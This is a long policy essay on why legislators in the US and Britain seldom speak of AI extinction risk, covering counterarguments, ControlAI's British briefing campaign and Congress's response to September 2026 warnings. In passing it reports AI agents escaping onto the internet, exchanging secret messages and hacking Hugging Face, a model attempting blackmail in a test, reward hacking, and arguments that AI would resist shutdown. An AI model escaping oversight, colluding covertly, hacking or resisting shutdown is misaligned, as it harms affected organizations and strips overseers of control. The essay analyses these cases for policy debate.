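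Events in China could weaken the charge even without a treaty. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and Beijing responded by halting similar work, an American pause would look less like surrender. But the accident might instead strengthen the charge, since Bessent already cites dangerous Chinese models as a reason for American companies to stay ahead.

A member who doesn't want to wait for diplomats could write a bill that limits American companies only after the president certifies that China has accepted the same limit and that inspectors can check compliance. Opponents could not easily say that the bill would let China take the lead. But it would do nothing until Beijing agreed, and a member who believes superintelligence is only a few years away may not think there is time for that.

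## Disbelief, party leaders and easier AI issues

Fear of ridicule, attack ads or the China charge can silence only officials who already take the warning seriously. Many have heard the claim that AI could kill everyone and think it is wrong, or at least unproven. There are serious arguments for this view.

### Arguments that the warning is wrong

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer's bipartisan group of senators held a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar spoke for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had popularized, arguing that religious language makes scientists sound like arrogant meddlers. She compared the fear of AI to an earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in Europe, would create a black hole and destroy the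 Earth. Physicists had written in earnest that such machines might be "black hole factories". The collider did no harm, and it helped physicists discover the Higgs boson.

The comparison shows that credentialed people can give dramatic warnings about dangers that do not exist. But physicists had good evidence that the collider was safe, since cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than its collisions, and there is no such record for superintelligence. The collider's builders also said that it was safe, whereas the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

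Despite her comparison, Omaar conceded that policymakers can't know which experts are right. She proposed an institute to watch for AGI, much as astronomers search for alien signals. It would design tests for AGI and plan what to do if someone built it. Robert Atkinson, the think tank's founder, took a similar position at the April 2026 roundtable.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case against the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. That argument holds that an advanced AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may find something useful and still not pursue it, because it cares about other things. He could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An AI that wanted some power might also stop far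 short of overthrowing humanity. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would want that much power and accept the consequences.

One argument for this is that developers reward an AI during training for something that only roughly matches what they want, so it learns the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in sight, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts such examples but points out that they mostly involve simple systems. Language models understand what people mean much better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

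In another attempt, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematically in 2021 that, in a certain model, keeping options open is the best choice under most possible sets of goals. In a simplified version, an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among four others. If its favorite outcome is equally likely to be any of the five, there is a four in five chance that it will prefer to keep running.

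Thorstad objects that training doesn't assign goals at random. A person who meets an old lady in the street could rob, blackmail or murder her, or help her across, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make most people likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown outcome with a "Dreamland" of many harmless ones, such as counting sheep, from which the AI can't return. Counting outcomes the same way implies that most AI systems would choose to go there and stay. If they would, the danger has an easy fix. If they would see through the trick, the number of options is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

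Thorstad's objection to the mathematics is stronger than his evidence from GPT-4o. The model's correct answer about what it ought to do doesn't show that it would do it. Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail in a test, and in 2026 models under test hacked other organizations, though these models could presumably have explained why such actions are wrong. Their behavior was still far from seizing power over humanity, so it doesn't prove the claim that Thorstad doubts.

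Even if Thorstad is right, AI could cause extinction in another way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI that pursues its own goals from AI that helps people make weapons such as new pathogens. Thorstad's paper concerns only the first. He claims only that the leading arguments fail, not that AI is safe. He thinks that strong policies need strong arguments, while Don Beyer thinks that a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is enough for Congress to act. Two legislators could therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it justifies action.

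Officials who have never read a philosophy paper may have a simpler reason for doubt, which is that people can turn a computer off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made this point in 2016. The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one", which, taken literally, is the policy of those who want to ban superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money, manipulate people and secure its own resources before anyone tried to turn it off. They have more faith in decisions made before anyone builds it.

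### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the warning does damage whether or not it is true. They argue that it takes up legislators' limited time when people already suffer from biased software, faked images and lost privacy. A company may also prefer a debate about future machines to one about its current products, because rules for machines that don't exist cost it nothing today. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the warning a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the warning encourages an arms race and lets a few technology executives dominate the discussion.

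Swoboda and colleagues found this objection "largely unsupported". They looked for four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- **More investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains that better.
- **More power for executives.** Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did it by playing risks down.
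- **Companies changing the subject to the future.** Google publicly apologized for its image generator's biased and inaccurate pictures, which suggests that present harms still worry companies.
- **Laws aimed at future systems.** In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophe.

They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider useless. Their evidence is a set of examples rather than a systematic count, and one co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A stronger test would measure whether committees spent less time on present harms after they began to discuss extinction.

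In Congress, at least, so few members talk about extinction that the topic can't have taken much time from other issues. But the objection that it distracts from them can still keep members quiet. A member who cares about biased software may believe that mentioning extinction would betray the people the software harms, and a member who doubts the warning can cite those people as a respectable reason to ignore it.

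### Telling disbelief from fear

Members who stay silent because they are afraid to speak out should sound more worried in private, or when a reporter withholds their names, than they do in public. They should also speak more freely once they have decided to retire. Members who don't believe the warning should say much the same thing in every setting.

What officials say in private suggests that they keep quiet more from fear than from disbelief, but this evidence comes mostly from campaigners. The official who told Nate Soares and other dinner guests that AI might wipe humanity out was more alarmed in private than most members are in public. But an official who dines with people worried about AI is unlikely to be typical. In Britain, staff and members of Parliament told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but García Martínez reports that more than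 100 legislators later signed one. Some silent legislators were clearly open to the claim, but they may not have been hiding a belief, since ControlAI's briefings could have persuaded them.

In the best-known anonymous remark, a ranking member expressed doubt rather than alarm, saying of Jacob Coxon, "I think he's wrong." This is only one person's view, however.

Mitt Romney's case is some evidence that retiring members may be more willing to speak of catastrophic risk. He had already announced that he would leave the Senate when he proposed oversight of the largest AI models in April 2024 and spoke of "existential" consequences. But the three senators who joined his proposal weren't leaving, and the proposal dealt with misuse rather than loss of control. A fairer test would compare what members said about AI before and after they announced their retirement, and compare both with what colleagues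 running again said.

A survey technique called a list experiment could measure hidden belief more directly. Researchers would ask half of a group of state legislators how many of four statements they agreed with, but not which ones. The other half would see the same four statements plus "AI could cause human extinction". If the first half agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, about 30 percent of legislators would believe the added statement. If only 10 percent said so when asked directly, about 20 percent would be hiding their belief.

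Such a survey would probably also find many legislators who have no settled view. *What Washington Says About AGI* found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members of Congress, some of whom may have thought too little about the risk to believe in it or reject it. Others hold mixed views. On September 13, 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson said that Americans shouldn't panic about the doomsday warnings, but also that the country needed safety measures "to ensure that AI doesn't run away", as Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*.

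### Power bills instead of extinction

An official who is unsure about extinction can respond to public anger at AI by working on easier issues, which, unlike superintelligence, have victims who can speak in public. A retiree whose electricity bill has doubled or a parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot can testify at a hearing, and a worker who lost a job to software can appear in a campaign ad. A law can help such people within a year or two, and they can thank the official who passed it.

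On September 16, 2026, eight days after Coxon's warning, the House acted on an easier issue, the cost of connecting data centers to the power grid. It voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require states to consider rules making data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, though states could reject those rules. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) noted that both lead sponsors, Colorado Republican Gabe Evans and Florida Democrat Kathy Castor, were in competitive races, as were many of the Republican cosponsors. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, said the bill did nothing meaningful about rising costs.

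The bill let members side with angry voters without opposing AI. Evans told the House that the country needed data centers to compete with China, but couldn't build them "on the back of Americans working hard to pay for electric bills". Johnson's office presented the bill as protection for "hardworking American families" (Turton, 2026, *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act*). Republicans also didn't have to defy Donald Trump, who had said that communities without data centers would be "backwards and poor". The bill would write parts of the White House's own voluntary pledge into law.

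Candidates running against the AI industry also had little need to mention catastrophe. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown attacked Jon Husted for supporting data centers as lieutenant governor, and won even though Husted was the lead sponsor of the Senate version of the ratepayer bill. Brown's attacks, like the "Data Center Darline" nickname in South Carolina and the promise in Texas to halt approvals, were about land, money and political loyalty, and did not depend on AI ever becoming dangerous. Mesa (2026) writes in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that the Democrats "leaned on AI skepticism" to win the midterms.

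It is less clear that the easier issues keep politicians from talking about extinction. Bernie Sanders talks about jobs, power bills and extinction together, and addressing the first two may make people more willing to listen to him about the third. The issues compete more clearly for time on the House floor, which is limited. On September 11 the House had only four workdays scheduled before the election, Solender reported, and its leaders had planned a vote on data centers but no broader effort to regulate AI.

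### Who decides what Congress discusses

Party leaders and the White House helped shift the AI debate toward whether states may regulate AI at all. On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration released a national framework that favored "light-touch" rules and urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to a student's column in The Progressive. Republicans in Congress had been trying to override those laws for about a year. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they circulated new language in November 2025, after the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state rules that July.

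The idea also had some Democratic support. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Members can debate a bill like this entirely in terms of states' rights or the burden on business, without saying what danger the state laws are meant to prevent.

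Johnson had the most control over what the House did after the September warnings. Members wrote to him urging him to cancel the recess, as Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had already called for a special session on AI. Johnson answered on television that people should "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium". He said AI companies could stop their own work at any time, that they disagreed about the rules, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than they were.

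The president gave Republicans even less reason to speak up. The day after Johnson's interviews, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Santaliz, 2026, *House votes to curb AI data center costs*). On September 29, hours before a White House lunch with AI executives, Johnson said of new safety rules, "I hope it's voluntary" (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*).

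Members can give speeches or post warnings online even when Johnson blocks a vote, so control of the agenda better explains why Congress hasn't passed a law than why so few members mention extinction. It does have some indirect effect, because fewer hearings give members fewer occasions to raise the risk. The June 2025 hearing on AGI, for example, prompted several members to bring up loss of control. Republicans who echo the warning also now contradict their own president, which probably matters more to them than the House agenda.

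Democratic leaders had reasons to wait too. Hakeem Jeffries, then the House minority leader, called for urgent action in ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026), but many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to be in the majority. One of Jeffries's aides had built an AI program that drafted political advice. Mesa reported that a September memo from the program recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested not echoing Coxon's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he hadn't known about the program and had never used its material, so the memo is poor evidence of what he thought.

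### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take over both chambers on January 3, they will decide which hearings to hold and be able to subpoena company executives and documents. They have nominated Jeffries for Speaker. Ted Lieu, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, will be on the House leadership team (Williams, 2026, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*). A member who wants to question an executive under oath about loss of control of AI will probably get the chance.

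Congress can hold hearings without the president's approval, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any AI bill must survive a possible veto from an administration that wants light rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in the House and, if all 100 senators vote, 67 votes in the Senate. Democrats expect to have at most 56 senators, so they would need at least 11 Republicans. Londono considers this a chance to pass modest rules. It could also give a Democrat a reason to propose something drastic, since a bill that can't become law will never be tested in practice. But a member who would rather pass something will look for issues that Trump might accept, and Trump has dismissed the danger of extinction as a hoax.

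The new majority may also have other priorities. Hendrix and Jackson track the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised. Their categories include chips, data centers, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House, but none is specifically for catastrophic risk. In November Jeffries promised a "wide-ranging" investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

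If Republican leaders were the main reason for the silence, many more Democrats should start describing AI as a catastrophic risk in 2027. The past gives little reason to expect this. Schumer's 2024 road map mentioned existential risk only once, even though Democrats controlled the Senate. The technology and the public mood have changed greatly since then, so the coming year will be a better test.

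### A warning with nothing to do

Halfway through one of ControlAI's briefings, a British legislator interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The legislator added that a person could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. García Martínez, who gave the briefing, contrasted superintelligence with a complaint about local buses. A legislator can press the bus company for another route and tell constituents about it, but can't single-handedly steer AI development.

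An official who warns of a danger also takes on some responsibility for it. If a member of Congress tells a town meeting that AI could kill everyone within ten years, a resident may ask what the member has done about it. Answering "I wrote a letter to an agency" would sound absurdly inadequate and make the warning look insincere. Calling for a ban would fit the danger better but commit the member to defending a drastic law against questions about jobs, medicine and China. The member can avoid both answers by not raising the subject.

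Johnson said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution". This was partly an excuse, because Congress already had several proposals. Stan lists independent auditors inside AI companies, new liability laws, government reviews of models, and a Senate bill that would let regulators block a model's release. Ro Khanna, the California Democrat, proposed banning self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. But Johnson was right that the companies didn't agree on a remedy, and nobody can yet show that any of these measures would keep a superintelligence under control. An official who backs the wrong one could spend years defending a law that companies oppose and safety experts consider useless.

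García Martínez responded to the legislator's question by bringing up practical steps earlier in her briefings. The steps that are easiest to explain may not work, though. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican, have a bill that would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. An official can describe it in a sentence, members of both parties can support it, and it addresses loss of control directly. But a superintelligence might be able to stop people from using the switch.

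## Two tests: briefings in Britain and the warnings of September 2026

ControlAI's campaign shows how British legislators respond when asked, one at a time, to sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Signing gives them an easy way to act on the warning. In September 2026, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic put the same warning to all of Congress at once, but members had to word any reply themselves.

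### A statement with "extinction" in it

ControlAI started approaching British legislators in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By February 2026 one adviser, Leticia García Martínez, had given 140 introductory briefings, usually with a colleague. She spoke to legislators in 126 of them and only to staff in the other 14. She reports that 42 percent of the sample were members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35 percent were from the unelected House of Lords (peers), and 22 percent were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

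She asked them to support a four-sentence statement. Signers note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialized AI, warn that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

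A signer therefore vouches for what experts have said, without predicting anything. Signing probably still counts as catastrophic framing, because extinction is one of the reasons given for the rules. But the framing is cautious, and a signer who is laughed at can point to the Nobel Prize winners.

Even so, the staffers and MPs who first saw the text all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing that word, and at times she thought they were right. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 legislators and about one in three of those she met had signed. ControlAI had more than 100 supporters by February 2026 and 125 by May 5.

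People who worked in Parliament had thus overestimated how much their colleagues feared the word. García Martínez doesn't say whether any of the MPs who made the prediction later signed. If some did, that would be a clear case of pluralistic ignorance, because they would have misjudged their colleagues while privately being willing to sign themselves.

Her briefings also reduce the risk of ridicule. She opens by showing legislators the 2023 statement and its signatories, and some remark that even Bill Gates signed it. If she opened by claiming that AI could cause extinction, a legislator would ask "How so?", and she has no scientific standing to answer. After showing the list, she explains why the signatories are worried, in phrases that legislators can repeat to constituents, such as AI being "grown, not built".

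García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI before the briefings, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Their staff rarely had time to study the subject, and some peers had no staff. A 45-minute briefing was evidently enough for many of them to take a public position, though signing a prepared text requires less knowledge than defending it in a debate.

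### Did support speed up after 40 to 50 names?

García Martínez describes three stages in gathering signatures. The first few were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to. Between about 10 and 40 or 50 names, support grew steadily as she gave more briefings. After that it grew faster, because supporters introduced her to colleagues and legislators felt safer once people they trusted had signed.

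This could happen without a tipping point. Suppose briefings bring in four signers a month, and every ten existing signers bring in one more. A campaign with 10 signers then gains five a month, one with 50 gains nine, and one with 100 gains 14. Once a campaign has more than 40, existing signers bring in more people than the briefings do, so it seems to have started spreading by itself.

The published totals allow a rough check. The table is based on the assumptions that a third of the first 70 or so legislators had signed by mid-May 2025 and that the February figure dates from mid-month.

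| Period | Signers gained | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to mid-May 2025 | About 24 | About 4 |
| Mid-May 2025 to mid-February 2026 | At least 77 | At least 8 |
| Mid-February to May 5, 2026 | At most 24 | At most 9 |

The pace roughly doubled after the first few months, which supports part of García Martínez's account. But she also wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which the number of signers does not show. The most receptive legislators may already have signed by then, or the advisers may have spent more time on debates and on arguing for a ban.

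An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, gives more evidence that signing became easier. By May 2026, about 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting had signed afterward. Applied to about 160 meetings, that rate gives around 78 signers. This would mean that roughly 60 percent of the later legislators signed, compared with about a third of the first 70. On the same estimate, around 47 other people signed by email or before their meeting began.

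Reassurance from colleagues could explain both figures, but so could practice, since García Martínez kept improving her pitch. She also cites AI's visible progress and sexualized deepfakes, which had made some legislators doubt that existing law was adequate. Pressure from voters seems to have mattered less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these produced only five to ten signers.

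### How impressive is 125?

The assessment is not independent. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they invited ControlAI to comment on a draft. They disclose this, but they also rely on ControlAI for most of the campaign's figures and conclude that the organization deserves more funding.

They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for the speed of recruiting legislators. That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Of the 125 signers, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering comparison:

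| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI had the hardest subject, as lgonza argues. When it started, Parliament had already passed major climate laws, but Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The People's Pledge had the support of polls, newspapers and dozens of rebellious MPs. Few MPs had thought about ControlAI's subject, yet the group recruited them about as quickly as Zero Hour did. That is an achievement, but a much smaller one than the total of 125 suggests.

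The people García Martínez met had also agreed to hear about the dangers of AI and were probably more open to the warning than those who ignored her emails, so her success rate can't be applied to Parliament as a whole. ControlAI could measure the effect of a briefing by choosing at random which MPs to approach first, then comparing their statements in debates with those of MPs it had not yet approached.

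The 46 or so MPs who signed are about 7 percent of the House of Commons, and the 32 signers from the devolved legislatures can't vote on a law for the whole country. Peers do not face voters, so if fear of voters kept politicians from signing, peers should have been much more willing to sign than MPs. Peers made up 35 percent of the people García Martínez briefed and about 37 percent of the signers, while MPs made up 42 percent of those briefed and 37 percent of the signers. Members of the devolved legislatures, who are also elected, were the most willing of all. These differences are small and suggest that fear of voters was at most a minor obstacle.

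Signing also carries little political risk, because the government had already promised binding rules and a name on a list doesn't commit an MP to a particular law. Far fewer MPs were willing to go further. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it. The House of Commons had not considered it by the May assessment.

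Some supporters did make the argument in their own words. MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025, and the House of Lords debated an international moratorium the next month. Speeches like these are closer than the signatures to what Congress lacks.

### Which barriers are lower in Britain

British MPs have less to fear from hostile campaign spending than American politicians do. British law limits what candidates and outside groups may spend on elections and bans paid political advertising on television. MPs also don't face American-style primaries. The AI industry concentrates on ministers instead. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies over 15 months, compared with roughly one for ControlAI.

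The charge that regulation would help China is also weaker in Britain, because Britain isn't leading the race to build advanced AI and a British law would slow only part of it. Senior British politicians have also made the subject respectable. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a security conference in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Republicans in Congress, by contrast, have a president who calls the danger a hoax.

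Ridicule, thin staffing and the low priority voters give the issue were still obstacles in Britain, but ControlAI overcame them often enough with about three people working on Parliament. An American campaign could probably do the same with some members. Any remaining difference between the two countries is therefore more likely to be due to money, China and hostile party leaders. But Britain differs from the United States in all three respects, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

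American legislators are also harder to reach. In about nine months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and met staff from more than 90 congressional offices, with a little over one full-time employee doing the work. In Britain, nine out of ten first briefings were with legislators themselves. An aide may find the argument convincing but can't sign for the member, and may be reluctant to recommend something that sounds absurd. At the British success rates, briefings with 18 members would produce six to nine supporters.

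### The hack that Congress mostly ignored

The American episode began with an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. In one, an agent wrote, "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

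Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for the testing group METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Members of Congress now had a real case to cite. Yet on September 4, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that no committee seemed to be preparing a hearing. When she asked people in Congress whether it would respond, they politely put her off. A staffer said that requests for hearings had disappeared "into the August recess void".

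Irwin blamed the calendar and competing business. The Senate was away until September 14, House leaders had just canceled two weeks of work so that members could campaign, and Congress was also dealing with a budget bill and the war in Iran.

A few members reacted strongly. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who was not among the 21 in the January count, warned of an "intelligence explosion" that could leave people under a "dystopian tyranny of AI agents we only imagined in sci-fi novels". He framed AI as a catastrophic risk while acknowledging that this sounded like fiction. He wanted Congress to require transparency, testing and outside audits.

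On September 3, Sanders and Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence. They cited the OpenAI agents, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged, and the use of AI to create new viruses. Coxon's warning came five days later, so it can't have prompted the bill.

### Coxon's post

On September 8 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and warned that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his post received more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

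Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic quickly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled former employee. It confirmed that people building the technology believed the prediction, though not that the prediction was right.

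By the morning of September 11, dozens of members had called for urgent action. Solender reported that most were Democrats and a handful were Republicans. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had earlier attacked AI regulation as a gift to China or established companies. On the daytime show *The View*, he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story.

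Donald Trump, by contrast, told reporters on September 10 that he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about failing to "win AI". The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as another round of panic about data centers.

Some critics on the left were also unimpressed. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) described the mood as "mass panic" and argued for using existing laws. They suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were spending investors' money very quickly, might want a slowdown for financial reasons. A Democrat who repeated the warning could therefore face scorn from both the president and progressives.

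On September 16 Sanders hosted a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Cotra and the physicist Max Tegmark. According to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), Hinton warned as he left that people had perhaps a year to set limits. Senators could ask basic questions without reporters listening. The privacy probably made it easier to attend, but it also meant that attending committed nobody to a public position.

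### What members asked for

It is easier to call for action on AI than to name the danger. The table sorts 15 members by their reported statements or proposals from around September 2026. The first row lists those who named extinction or human loss of control over AI as a danger, or who proposed a law aimed directly at loss of control.

| Statement or proposal | Democrats and one independent | Republicans |
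|---|---|---|
| Names extinction or loss of control | Casar, Liccardo, Lieu, Sanders | None |
| Asks only for safeguards or action | Gallego, Gottheimer, Kelly, Khanna, Landsman, Morelle, Olszewski | Cruz, Lawler, Luna, Moran |

Only four of the 15 are in the first row, and three of those four had spoken or announced their bill before Coxon's post. The fourth, Lieu, had signed the 2023 statement and responded in September by promoting his "kill switch" bill. A law requiring such a switch makes sense only if an AI might not stop when people want it to.

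Several placements are debatable. Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill with Lieu, but that week he also said that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking. Counting his bill instead of his statement would put a Republican in the first row. Cruz's "catastrophic risks" could include extinction or just mean a large cyberattack.

Anna Paulina Luna urgently demanded a special session on "what the future of the U.S. looks like", without saying what she feared. Ruben Gallego proposed his select committee in response to the extinction warnings but avoided endorsing them. On September 3, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Despite its title, the bill would only have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

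The sample isn't random. Reporters tend to quote the most striking statements, which would inflate the count in the first row, but they also quote only fragments, and a member's full post may have gone further. The pattern is still lopsided enough to suggest that most of the dozens who responded did not adopt the warning themselves.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of the two Republicans in the January count whose main worry was humanity, is not in the table because his contribution was a hearing. On September 30 he chaired a Senate subcommittee, with Andy Kim of New Jersey as its senior Democrat, where the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo testified. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI companies will fully automate their own research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent, and warned of groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate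 Testimony Sept 2026*). Whatever Hawley said himself, he helped spread the warning by giving Kokotajlo an official platform.

### The bill of September 23

Sanders and Casar unveiled the full text of their bill two weeks after Coxon's post. The bill would ban superintelligence and require companies to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing advanced systems, and to get the department's approval before releasing them. It would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, modifying themselves or helping to design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call.

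Several employees of AI companies endorsed the proposed ban. Cappelletti reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Such endorsements help a sponsor answer accusations of exaggeration because they come from people whose employers would have to obey the ban.

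Even so, the two sponsors, who were ready to ban superintelligence, also talked about less frightening ideas. When Sanders presented the bill to reporters, he warned of more familiar disasters, including an event on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear accident or a pandemic, and damage to democracy and the financial system. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

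Casar also said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Trump had told the United Nations the day before that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help, but the American ban would take effect whether or not any were reached, which left the bill's supporters open to the charge that they would let China get ahead.

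Potential presidential candidates chose politically safer measures. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, published a plan to regulate AI that week, and Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, had just ordered faster work on a state law providing for independent oversight of AI companies. Both seemed to expect voters to care about AI by 2028, but neither measure came close to a ban on superintelligence.

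The preference for milder language lasted into the winter. In November the House's new bipartisan AI caucus and John Hickenlooper both raised the danger of losing control of AI, a risk that members of either party could now mention. Extinction still came up much less often, and on December 1 Sanders was still the most prominent senator to warn of it.

### What changed between September 4 and September 11

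Irwin found Congress quiet on September 4, and Solender counted dozens of alarmed members on September 11. Little else about Congress changed that week. The same leaders controlled the agenda, the election was still two months away, the super PACs had the same money, and China was as close behind as before. So none of these barriers can have been strong enough to stop members from calling for action on AI.

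The fear of ridicule seems to have eased the most. After Coxon's post, a member could respond to a warning that millions of people had already read, instead of having to raise it themselves. The post did more than a real attack by rogue agents because the attack needed explaining, while any voter could understand the post's central claim. But the post came after the attack, and might have had much less effect without it.

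News coverage alone could have produced much of this response. Politicians comment on whatever people are discussing, especially before an election, and a post on X takes little effort. If that was the main reason, members who spoke up in September should have stopped by December. Some didn't, such as Gallego, who was still promoting his committee in late November, but nobody has published a count of how many others kept speaking.

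Members may also have been following the industry's lead. OpenAI said that week that it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, and Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, argued that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". It takes little courage to ask for rules that a leading company has already requested. Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown and Sam Altman's decision to delay selling shares in OpenAI can't explain the first wave of statements, because both came after September 11, but they may have kept attention on the subject.

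Most members who spoke still didn't mention extinction. The ranking member who scoffed at Coxon showed that ridicule was still a risk, and the president's "hoax" post on September 14 raised that risk for Republicans. Voters still ranked AI low in October. Members could also ask for safeguards, which would satisfy anyone who was worried and leave members free to support whichever law eventually seemed likely to pass.

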